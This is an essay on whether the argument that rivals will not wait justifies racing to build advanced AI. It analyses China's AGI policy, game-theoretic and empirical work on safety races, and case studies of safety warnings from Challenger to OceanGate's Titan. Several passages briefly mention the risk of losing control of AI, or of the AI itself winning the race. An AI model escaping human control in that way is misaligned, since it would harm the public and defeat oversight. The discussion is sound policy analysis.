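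The claim that China is racing to build AGI could be true even if companies profit from it, so China's behaviour is better evidence than the companies' motives. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and focuses on using AI across the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. Several heads of Chinese AI companies do want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

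Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They add "at any rate in public", an important qualification because a government could hide such a project. They also rely partly on the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with Transformer's writer on the research behind its article, so the paper and the article are less independent than they look.

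China can also be a serious rival without aiming for superintelligence. A Chinese company that sells a cheaper and nearly as good model will take customers from American companies, whatever goals its government sets in its five-year plan.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that the race to AGI is mainly between companies based in the United States. If so, "rivals will not wait" may be true of each company and still be a poor argument against regulation, because Congress can make all the American companies follow the same rule. The argument then works only to the extent that foreign companies would catch up.

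### When a forecast helps to make itself true

The claim that "rivals will not wait" could help make itself true if each side would prefer to wait as long as it trusted the other to do the same. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can likewise make it fail, because customers who believe it take their money out. If each side would go ahead even if it trusted the other to wait, the claim would have no more effect on the outcome than a forecast has on the rain.

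Suppose two countries must each decide whether to wait for better safety research or race. The outcomes have these invented values for the country choosing.

| | The other country waits | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country waits | 10 | 0 |
| This country races | 8 | 4 |

In a simple model, two countries each choose whether to race or wait. Waiting is worth 10 to a country if the other also waits and 0 if the other races. Racing is worth 8 if the other waits and 4 if both race. Racing alone is worth less than waiting together because the country that races might lose control of what it builds. If *q* is the probability that the other country will wait, waiting is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*), so waiting is better when *q* is above two thirds. If each country thinks the other is 80% likely to wait, both wait. If speeches about a race lower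 that figure to 60%, both race, and each government can then point to the other's racing as proof that its distrust was justified.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 12. Racing is then better whatever the other country does, so the speeches make no difference. This is a prisoner's dilemma, while the first case is sometimes called a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma. They reason that if it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race could start a war, end in loss of control or undermine liberal democracy, so states that care most about survival should prefer that nobody races. But whether states see it this way depends on what their governments believe. A government confident that it can control superintelligence will think that racing alone is worth 12, and better relations with the other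 country won't change its mind.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the dangers of both an AI race and talk of one. It warns that a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely, and suggests describing AI development in ways that encourage collaboration. A 2019 commentary from CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues that the real danger for each country is the perception of a race, which would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

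These are arguments about what race rhetoric might do, and there is little direct evidence of its effect. In 2025 the US government published an AI plan that opened with the claim that the country was in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. A forecast that rivals will not wait would come true in this way, though a single remark can't show how much Chinese policy changed. Some of the rhetoric was also a response to real events, since American fears of a race grew after China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

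### How a race can lower safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives a simple mathematical model of a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

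Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds *d* to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so the probability of disaster is

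1 − *s* = 1 − μ/(*en*),

or zero if μ is at least *en*.

If μ and the enmity *e* are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity reduces the probability to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. If two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

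In this model, rhetoric about rivals would work by raising *e*. Marc Andreessen has written that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not, and a team that agrees with him has an *e* close to 1. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. But a high *e* can also be accurate. If a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, a team isn't making a mistake by taking risks to prevent it.

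The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, the first AI decides everything, and the teams can't make agreements and have no regulator. Two online shops are in a very different position, because the one whose agent is ready second still has a business.

### An experiment on racing

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online and had each one play a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either a safe move, which took them forward 1 step, or an unsafe one, which took them forward 1.5 steps.

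An unsafe move also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe move earned 1 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players shared them if they tied. But anyone who won or tied could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of their moves that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

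Even at 90%, a player can gain by being slightly reckless. If both players make nine safe moves, each gets 59 points. If one player makes one of her nine moves unsafe, she wins the whole prize by half a step, with a 10% chance of losing it, so her expected score is about 99 points.

Both of the researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. Players played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played. The group with a 10% maximum risk, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, made unsafe moves more often than either of the other groups, so people did respond to a large difference in risk.

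The researchers then explored what else might explain the choices, using a main regression that covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. A player's odds of making an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if an opponent had just made one, assuming the player's own last move had been safe and the race was roughly level. Players who were behind also chose unsafe moves more often in some circumstances.

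The link with the opponent's last move is fairly strong, but the link with falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is fragile. When both players had just played safe, this second link was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). It disappeared after a player's own unsafe move. In the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, both links narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057 and 0.064). Since every player had a rival, the experiment also can't show whether people take more risks in a race than alone.

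The experiment can show even less about firms. A firm usually has several rivals, and it has regulators, lawyers, a reputation and employees who may object. Its managers don't know the probability of failure, whereas the players could see theirs on the screen. The players risked only their own winnings, but an AI company's failure can hurt its customers or the public. The players also heard no rhetoric about rivals, but saw what their opponents had done. A false report that a rival was cutting corners might have had the same effect, which would be easy to test with a similar game.

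### Whether delay reduces the danger

For the online shop, the third premise is usually false. The main danger is that its agent will harm its own customers, and testing reduces that danger whatever other shops do. Suppose three months of tests would cut the probability of a $1 million failure from 6% to 1%, saving $50,000 on average. The shop should wait if the delay costs $10,000 a month, or $30,000 in total, but not if competition raises the cost to $20,000 a month, or $60,000 in total. Competition can therefore make testing too expensive, but the shop still has to compare the cost with the benefit.

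The premise is more plausible for dangers that everyone shares. If one of ten equally careful AI companies stops work for a year, the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system may hardly change. Katja Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that whether to race depends on factors including how much safety a slower pace adds, how much one party's precautions protect everyone, how others respond, and whether coming second means a small loss or a major disaster. She also pointed out that the AI itself might win the race, in which case rushing could be the losing move.

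Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, questions whether giving up safety rules would give a country much of a lead. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that good rules often help innovation, although much of the research concerns environmental regulation, and AI may be different. If leads vanish within months, a country gains little by giving up safety to get ahead and loses less by coming second. That reasoning would fail if AI improved so fast that a lead of a few months became permanent.

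### When being late is costly

Some races are real, and a side can lose one because it is cautious about giving systems authority. A warship under attack by several missiles may have seconds to respond. If an officer must approve every shot, the ship may sink, so navies have long had defensive guns that can fire automatically. An enemy that has given its weapons this authority will not wait for others to decide whether to do the same.

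Waiting a year to use a system that finds tumours earlier can lead to deaths, even when there is no rival. A company that falls far behind may lose customers permanently, and if it goes bankrupt, its high standards no longer protect anyone. If a careful AI company drops out, the remaining companies, which may be less careful, set the pace of development.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that a lead can make AI safer, because a country that is well ahead can slow down at the most dangerous moment. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. But the lead in the model is a lead in capability,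 which a team can't increase by skipping precautions. The model is therefore a reason to spend more on research, but not to drop safety tests.

Rendall and colleagues raise further objections. The United States might lose the race, or China might attack before it loses. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner assumes that the government would use its lead to work on safety, but Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so.

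There is also an argument that faster AI development would make the world more stable. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers by experts who disagree about whether the greatest danger comes from the race or from the ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody can be sure how powerful anyone else is. If the ambiguous period is more dangerous, that is a reason to get through it quickly. Rendall and colleagues agree that such uncertainty could cause a war, since both sides might expect to win, but they think a race would make the uncertainty worse.

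*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that no American policy on cars aims to beat China in a car race. Treating AI as a race requires a special assumption, such as that AI will soon speed up all other technology. This assumption is plausible. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI may already be starting to speed up its own development, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering. But anyone who argues for racing on this basis must also accept that such a speedup would make losing control of AI more likely.

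### Whether voters would trade safety for speed

Rules that slow AI down are politically viable only if voters will tolerate them, whatever the rules' merits. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if this might mean giving up the American lead to China. Republicans were less keen than other voters, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it.

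In a March 2025 survey by the same firm, most voters wanted to keep the US lead in AI and slow China's progress, but most also wanted stricter rules, even if these made American companies less competitive.

People can easily agree to give something up when they are only answering a survey. These voters heard that the country might lose its lead, but in a real campaign they would hear about lost jobs or a stronger Chinese army, and some would change their minds. Many may also care too little about AI for it to affect their vote. Still, politicians who oppose strict rules because China would pull ahead are using a reason that most of these voters had heard and rejected.

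## Warnings that were scorned and later borne out

An argument about rivals can override a warning without anyone disputing the danger. Ridicule might do the same. Disasters are useful for studying this effect because investigators often question the decision-makers and publish their correspondence. Five warnings from the past forty years are unusually well documented. All five came true at least in part, so they can't show how often scorned warnings are right, but they can help to show how the scorn affected decisions.

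### Challenger, 1986

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas. The engineers feared that cold rubber would harden and seal too slowly. Roger Boisjoly, who argued hardest for delay, compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

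Their main evidence came from the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F. Hot gas had got past the first ring in a joint and left jet-black grease around almost a third of the joint. Boisjoly recalled in *Telecon Meeting* that his memory of inspecting this hardware drove him on the day of the argument. He had already warned in a memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, that Thiokol risked "losing a flight" unless it assigned a team to the joint.

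NASA's staff reasonably objected that gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but he couldn't quantify his concern and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". Rings had also sealed in two tests at 30°F, although not in a real joint.

The engineers made the case for delay look weaker than it was, because nobody on the call compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later calculated from the data available before the launch that the risk of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%.

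The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony from nearly everyone involved, and no witness recalled anyone calling the engineers cowards or alarmists. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. He testified that his words were "somewhat appalled" and referred to how Thiokol had interpreted some of its data. He also told the meeting that he would not launch against the company's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. He may also have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, but he testified that he had met nobody outside the Florida launch site who heard this.

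Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. But NASA had classified the joint since 1982 as one with no backup, so the managers were relying on a second seal that, under NASA's rules, they were not supposed to count on. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

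Mason told investigators that Hardy's remark had made little difference to him and had probably affected the junior engineers more. Lund recalled that it made him wonder what he had missed. A rebuke from an important customer can raise such doubts in an engineer without stigmatising him.

Lund gave a better explanation for changing his mind. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He didn't notice this reversal until days later. He couldn't prove that the boosters weren't ready, because every damaged joint had held so far. As with the shop's agent, reversing the burden of proof meant that inconclusive evidence no longer prevented approval.

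The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position on launching Challenger at NASA's urging and against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that the officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument over launching in the cold. The launch director told the commission that, if he had known, he would have waited until the temperature reached 53°F.

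The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a rival account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), based on what she calls the normalization of deviance. The designers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When a ring came back eroded, engineers investigated, worked out how much margin was left and accepted erosion of that size as normal. Slightly worse erosion then looked like a small step from what they had already accepted. On this account, managers mostly followed the rules, and the danger came to look routine without anyone hiding it or silencing anyone.

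Much of the commission's own evidence supports Vaughan. Six times in a row, NASA had waived a formal restriction on launching with the joint problem, and its booster office had stopped recording erosion as an anomaly. Boisjoly himself testified that he had been comfortable about flying in normal conditions. Vaughan also points out that NASA's reviewers routinely attacked contractors' data, so the harsh reception that night was not unusual. She adds that a limit of 53°F was hard to reconcile with what Thiokol had said at earlier reviews.

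Her account explains the years before the launch better than the last hour. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly still thought the launch was dangerous, but he had already argued against it and lost. The officials in Florida took the silence for agreement. That silence came more from defeat than from fear of a label. Stigma explains little of the decision to launch, which owed much more to a reversed burden of proof, a valued customer and years of honest misjudgement about the rings.

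### Rajan at Jackson Hole, 2005

In August 2005 central bankers met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to celebrate Alan Greenspan's years as chairman of the Federal Reserve. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005). He accepted that new kinds of finance had made the world "much better off" on balance, but argued that they had also changed how financial managers were paid, and so which risks they took.

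Bankers used to earn a fairly fixed salary and feared a run on the bank, so they were very cautious. The newer investment managers gained more from good returns than they lost from bad ones, and investors judged them against their competitors. This encouraged them to take tail risks, which pay well in most years but very rarely cause a huge loss. Investors can't see such a risk until it goes wrong. Managers also had a reason to copy each other, since a manager who invests like his competitors is unlikely to do much worse than they do. Banks kept the most complicated part of the risks they created, and Rajan doubted that they could still supply cash to everyone else in a panic. He concluded that there might be "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown".

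His evidence was a theory of incentives and market data suggesting that banks had not become safer. He had no estimate of the size of the danger and asked for more study. He suggested that regulators might meanwhile take precautions, such as getting managers to invest some of their own wealth in what they managed.

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replied that the paper's premise was misguided. Walker, in *Raghuram Rajan*, an interview with the economist, quotes Summers as attacking its "basic, slightly Luddite premise". Some printed versions have "lead-eyed" instead of "Luddite", presumably because a transcriber misheard him. Summers compared finance to transport, where people who rely on aircraft and large airports suffer worse disruption when something fails but are far better off than people who walk. He agreed that markets could amplify their own movements, but objected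 mainly to the paper's leaning towards restriction.

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave the fullest reply in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He argued that individual investors could now take more risk if they wanted to, but that spreading losses among many people made the whole system sturdier. He pointed out that share prices had fallen sharply between 2001 and 2003 without cutting off credit, and that output and inflation had been steadier for twenty years. Japan, which had kept the old bank-centred model, had suffered the worst financial trouble of any industrial economy. He also expected the firms that employed investment managers to protect their own reputations, and warned that rules on pay would be easy to evade.

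These were serious arguments from good evidence, but twenty calm years are roughly what one would see whether or not a rare disaster had become slightly more likely. Kohn also wrote that he did not share Rajan's "nostalgia" for bank-dominated finance, although Rajan had explicitly said in the paper that he did not want to go back to it. Rajan told Walker that his critics thought he was against financial innovation and wanted the old, heavily regulated banking back. Both "Luddite" and the milder "nostalgia" replaced his proposal with one that was easier to reject.

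The 2008 crisis confirmed much of the warning. Banks were at its centre, cash became scarce, and the insurer AIG nearly collapsed because it had sold protection against defaults on a vast scale. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009), Rajan said insurers had written these contracts as if nobody would ever ask them to pay. But he also said he had never expected a crisis so bad.

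A single crisis is limited evidence about a small probability. Suppose Rajan had put the risk of a crisis at 4% a year and his critics had put it at 1%. The probability of a crisis within three years would then have been about 11.5% by his estimate and 3% by theirs, so a crisis in that period should multiply the odds favouring his estimate over theirs by nearly four. That is real support, but it would equally support anyone who had chosen 4% for a different reason.

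The evidence on Rajan's explanation is mixed. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis if their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders, and some evidence that they did worse. Chief executives did not sell their shares before the crisis, and they lost enormous sums. This counts against the idea that a personal stake is enough to make managers careful, since people don't protect themselves from a loss they don't expect. It is weaker evidence about the traders and fund managers below them, who were closer to Rajan's main concern. Foote, Gerardi and Willen, in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, argue that borrowers and investors acted sensibly given their beliefs about house prices, which were far too optimistic. They don't think financial innovation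 explains those beliefs any better than other causes do. Rajan's account of managers following each other into a boom partly fits this picture, but sincere optimism can produce a boom even without badly designed bonuses.

The Jackson Hole meeting had no proposal to vote on, and before the crisis regulators made no major change of the kind Rajan had suggested. Rajan told the Minneapolis Fed that some of the hostility arose because he seemed to be spoiling Greenspan's farewell. He thought a bigger cause was the general belief that private firms could look after themselves and that the Federal Reserve could repair the damage if they failed. Kohn had set out that belief at length in prepared remarks before the open discussion in which Summers spoke. The insult may have discouraged younger economists from taking up the subject, though nobody has measured this. Sincere but mistaken confidence in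 markets and central banks explains the lack of action much better than stigma does.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing gave software on the 737 MAX the authority to push the plane's nose down without the pilots' approval. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. So Boeing added MCAS, software that moved part of the tail to lower the nose if a sensor indicated too steep an angle. MCAS followed a fixed rule and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the modern sense. But it acted unless stopped, and stopping it was the job of pilots whose manuals did not mention it.

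The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. As first designed, MCAS also needed a separate reading of the forces on the aircraft before it acted, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the force requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again a few seconds after a pilot had corrected it. Each change had an engineering reason, but together they meant that one broken sensor could cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

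*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, describes how a Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, the fault that later mattered. In 2012, a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, so it did not consider a wrongful activation in normal flight dangerous enough to require a second sensor. The committee did not find that anyone mocked the engineer, but the answer his colleagues gave him rested on a mistaken estimate of how pilots would react.

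In June 2017 the Indonesian airline Lion Air was considering simulator sessions for its pilots before they flew Boeing's 737 MAX. In messages that Boeing later gave to Congress, a Boeing employee complained that the airline might need a simulator "because of their own stupidity" and called its staff "idiots". Boeing persuaded the airline not to hold the sessions. The company had strong financial reasons, because it was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly after a short computer course. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million for each aircraft if regulators required simulator training.

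On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated was reading about 21 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS more than twenty times before they lost control. Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely.

These facts don't show that the joke about Lion Air led to the 189 deaths. The airline had not asked to train for an MCAS failure, since it didn't know that MCAS existed, and the simulators of the time did not reproduce one properly. More practice might have helped the crew to cope with several alarms at once, or it might have made no difference. Boeing had also decided to use one sensor before anyone sent the messages, so the contempt in them can't have caused that decision.

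After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, because it expected a reminder about the emergency procedure to protect pilots in the meantime. This decision did not depend on scorn either. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once for each event.

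In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. Money and a bad assumption about pilots explain the design and the missing training. Contempt for a cautious customer probably made it easier for Boeing's staff to argue their case without asking why the airline was worried.

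### Uber's self-driving car, 2018

On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the employee who was supposed to take over in an emergency was watching a television show on her phone.

Five days earlier, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving operation, had emailed its executives and lawyers. The news site The Information reported on the email that December. Miller wrote that the cars were damaged in collisions nearly every other day in February, and that some of the people in the driver's seat seemed poorly vetted or trained. He added, "We shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles." He wanted a second person back in each car and far fewer cars on the road. He had a record of collisions to support his warning, which is better evidence than most safety warnings have, although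 the collisions were mostly minor.

In its 2019 report on the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software did. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then alternately as an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed its response for one second, while the car travelled about 17 metres.

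Uber had added the one-second delay on purpose. Its cars had braked hard for hazards that were not there, so the engineers made them pause to check. They also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking in case the two systems interfered with each other. The delay reduced false alarms but increased the risk of missing real hazards. Hard braking for no reason is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time, so the delay was defensible as long as someone in the car was ready to brake. But Uber had weakened that protection in late 2017 by cutting the crew from two people to one.

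The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed its risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failings to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit had no safety manager and no formal safety plan. The driver looked at her phone for about a third of the journey. Cameras in the car could have revealed such habits, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

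Nobody has reported that Uber's managers ridiculed Miller or punished him for writing. They had not acted on his email within five days, but even a careful company might have needed longer to reorganise a test programme. The case shows that an organisation can miss a warning with little or no ridicule. Uber had no safety manager, so it was nobody's job to stop the cars when such an email arrived.

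Schedule pressure probably mattered more than stigma. The New York Times reported soon after the crash that the team was preparing to show the cars to Uber's new chief executive and hoped to offer rides without drivers in Arizona by the end of the year. Neither goal was absurd, given the good record its competitor Waymo has since built. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again and created a proper safety management system, which the board praised. Uber made these changes within months, so it could have made them before the crash. The available evidence points to a hurried schedule and an honest but careless belief that one person could watch a car for hours, and it shows no clear role for stigma in Uber's decisions.

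### OceanGate's Titan, 2018 to 2023

The clearest case of hostility towards someone who gave a warning is OceanGate, an American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. Its founder, Stockton Rush, built the hull partly from carbon fibre, a light material that earlier passenger submersibles had not relied on at such depths. At the wreck's depth of nearly 4,000 metres, the water presses on every square centimetre with the weight of about 400 kilograms.

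David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the vessel in January 2018 and gave Rush a written report. He objected that nobody had scanned the finished hull for hidden flaws, although an offcut of the material had visible gaps. He also learned that the viewport's maker would certify it only to 1,300 metres. OceanGate planned to rely on sensors to detect the sound of the carbon fibre starting to break. Lochridge argued that they might give only milliseconds of warning before the hull collapsed.

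Rush called a meeting the next day, argued with Lochridge for about two hours and then dismissed him. Lochridge complained to the federal agency that protects whistleblowers, and OceanGate sued him for revealing confidential information. Its lawyers stressed that he was not an engineer. That was a fair reason to give less weight to his opinion of a new material, but a poor reason not to scan the hull, since a scan would have shown whether he was right. The two sides settled before the end of the year, and Lochridge withdrew his complaint.

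Outsiders gave similar warnings. In March 2018 more than thirty specialists signed a letter, drafted for the Marine Technology Society, urging Rush to have Titan tested under the supervision of an independent certifying body. When Rob McCallum, who organises deep-sea expeditions, pressed the same point by email, Rush replied that he was tired of people in the industry who "try to use a safety argument to stop innovation". He added that he took warnings that he would kill someone as "a serious personal insult". Rush had responded to a concern about the hull by questioning his competitors' motives and defending his honour, and neither addressed whether the hull would hold.

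Rush also had reasons for skipping certification. It took years, and inspectors had no established rules for a carbon-fibre hull. OceanGate argued in 2019 that most accidents at sea are caused by operators' mistakes, which inspecting a design does not prevent. In an interview with Smithsonian Magazine the same year, Rush called the commercial submersible industry "obscenely safe" and blamed its regulations for its lack of innovation. An industry with no deaths for decades may indeed be forgoing useful things. But its safety record came almost entirely from certified vessels, so it gave no reason to expect that an uncertified one would be safe.

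In 2019 OceanGate found a crack in the hull that Lochridge had inspected, and it built a new one. The flaws he saw were therefore not in the hull that later failed, which complicates the claim that he was proved right. His broader objection still applied, because OceanGate again went to sea without independent certification. Titan reached the Titanic thirteen times in 2021 and 2022. Each successful dive made the next look safer, much as each surviving O-ring had done, although repeated pressure may have been weakening the hull.

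On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded on its way down, killing Rush and the four people with him. The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation concluded in its August 2025 report that the disaster was preventable. After a dive in July 2022, the people on board heard a loud bang, and the hull's sensors then recorded a lasting change in how it responded to pressure. OceanGate did not investigate properly and kept using the vessel, which it then stored outdoors through a Canadian winter. Lochridge had therefore been partly wrong about the sensors, since they detected the change almost a year before the implosion. But by then nobody at the company both knew how to interpret the sensor data and had the power to stop the dives.

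The board found that OceanGate had used the threat of dismissal to discourage staff and contractors from raising safety concerns. Investigators took sworn testimony from people who had worked there, so this is much closer to direct evidence of a penalty for caution than anything in the other four cases. The board also criticised the government's slow handling of Lochridge's complaint, which might have brought inspectors to the company five years before the implosion. Delay and poor coordination at the agency weakened his warning, but nobody there had mocked him.

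It is harder to tell whether Rush would have chosen differently if he had respected his critics. He was short of money, and certification would have been expensive. He also trusted the design enough to dive in it himself, so he was not knowingly sacrificing other people's lives for profit. If he sincerely believed that safety arguments were excuses, he could have made the same decision whether or not his staff spoke up. Even so, stigma explains more here than at NASA, the Federal Reserve, Boeing or Uber, because Rush's contempt for cautious people helped to remove the employee best placed to stop him. Lack of money and overconfidence explain much of the rest.

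## Warnings that proved wrong or cost more than they saved

Precautions sometimes hold back machines that would have been safe, or do more harm than the danger they guard against. Stockton Rush complained that people used safety arguments to stop innovation, but he was wrong about his own submersible. False alarms leave little evidence, so the most useful cases are the ones where people eventually dropped a precaution or researchers could measure the losses it caused.

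### The third person in the cockpit

Many early jet airliners had a captain, a copilot and a flight engineer, who monitored the engines and other systems. As automation took over much of the engineer's work, manufacturers began to design jets for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a large American union, resisted. According to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*, the first Boeing 737s flew with crews of three in the late 1960s partly because of the union's policy.

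In August 1980 the US Federal Aviation Administration approved a new jet, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two. ALPA objected vigorously, and in March 1981 President Reagan appointed a three-member task force to examine the question. The union argued that two pilots could be overwhelmed at busy moments, and that automated systems were less reliable than their makers claimed and often added work. It also wanted a third crew member to watch for other aircraft and to serve as a spare if a pilot fell ill.

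Some people thought the union was only protecting jobs. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, rejected this charge, along with the opposite charge that the airlines cared only about profit. They reasoned that pilots had no interest in bankrupting their employers, and that airline executives flew on the same aircraft as everyone else. This isn't conclusive, since a union can gain from a cost too small to bankrupt anyone. But the task force did not need to know the union's motives, because it could look at the accidents.

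The study covered 230 accidents on scheduled US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
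| Crew-related accidents, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in total accidents per departure was statistically significant, and it came mostly from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s, which are little evidence about the effect of crew size. Three-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per hour, but they flew longer routes. Since most accidents happen near airports, rates per departure are more informative.

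McLucas and colleagues concluded that two-person crews were "at least as safe" as three-person crews, a rather stronger claim than their data support. Their rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half the three-person rate to nearly 40% above it.

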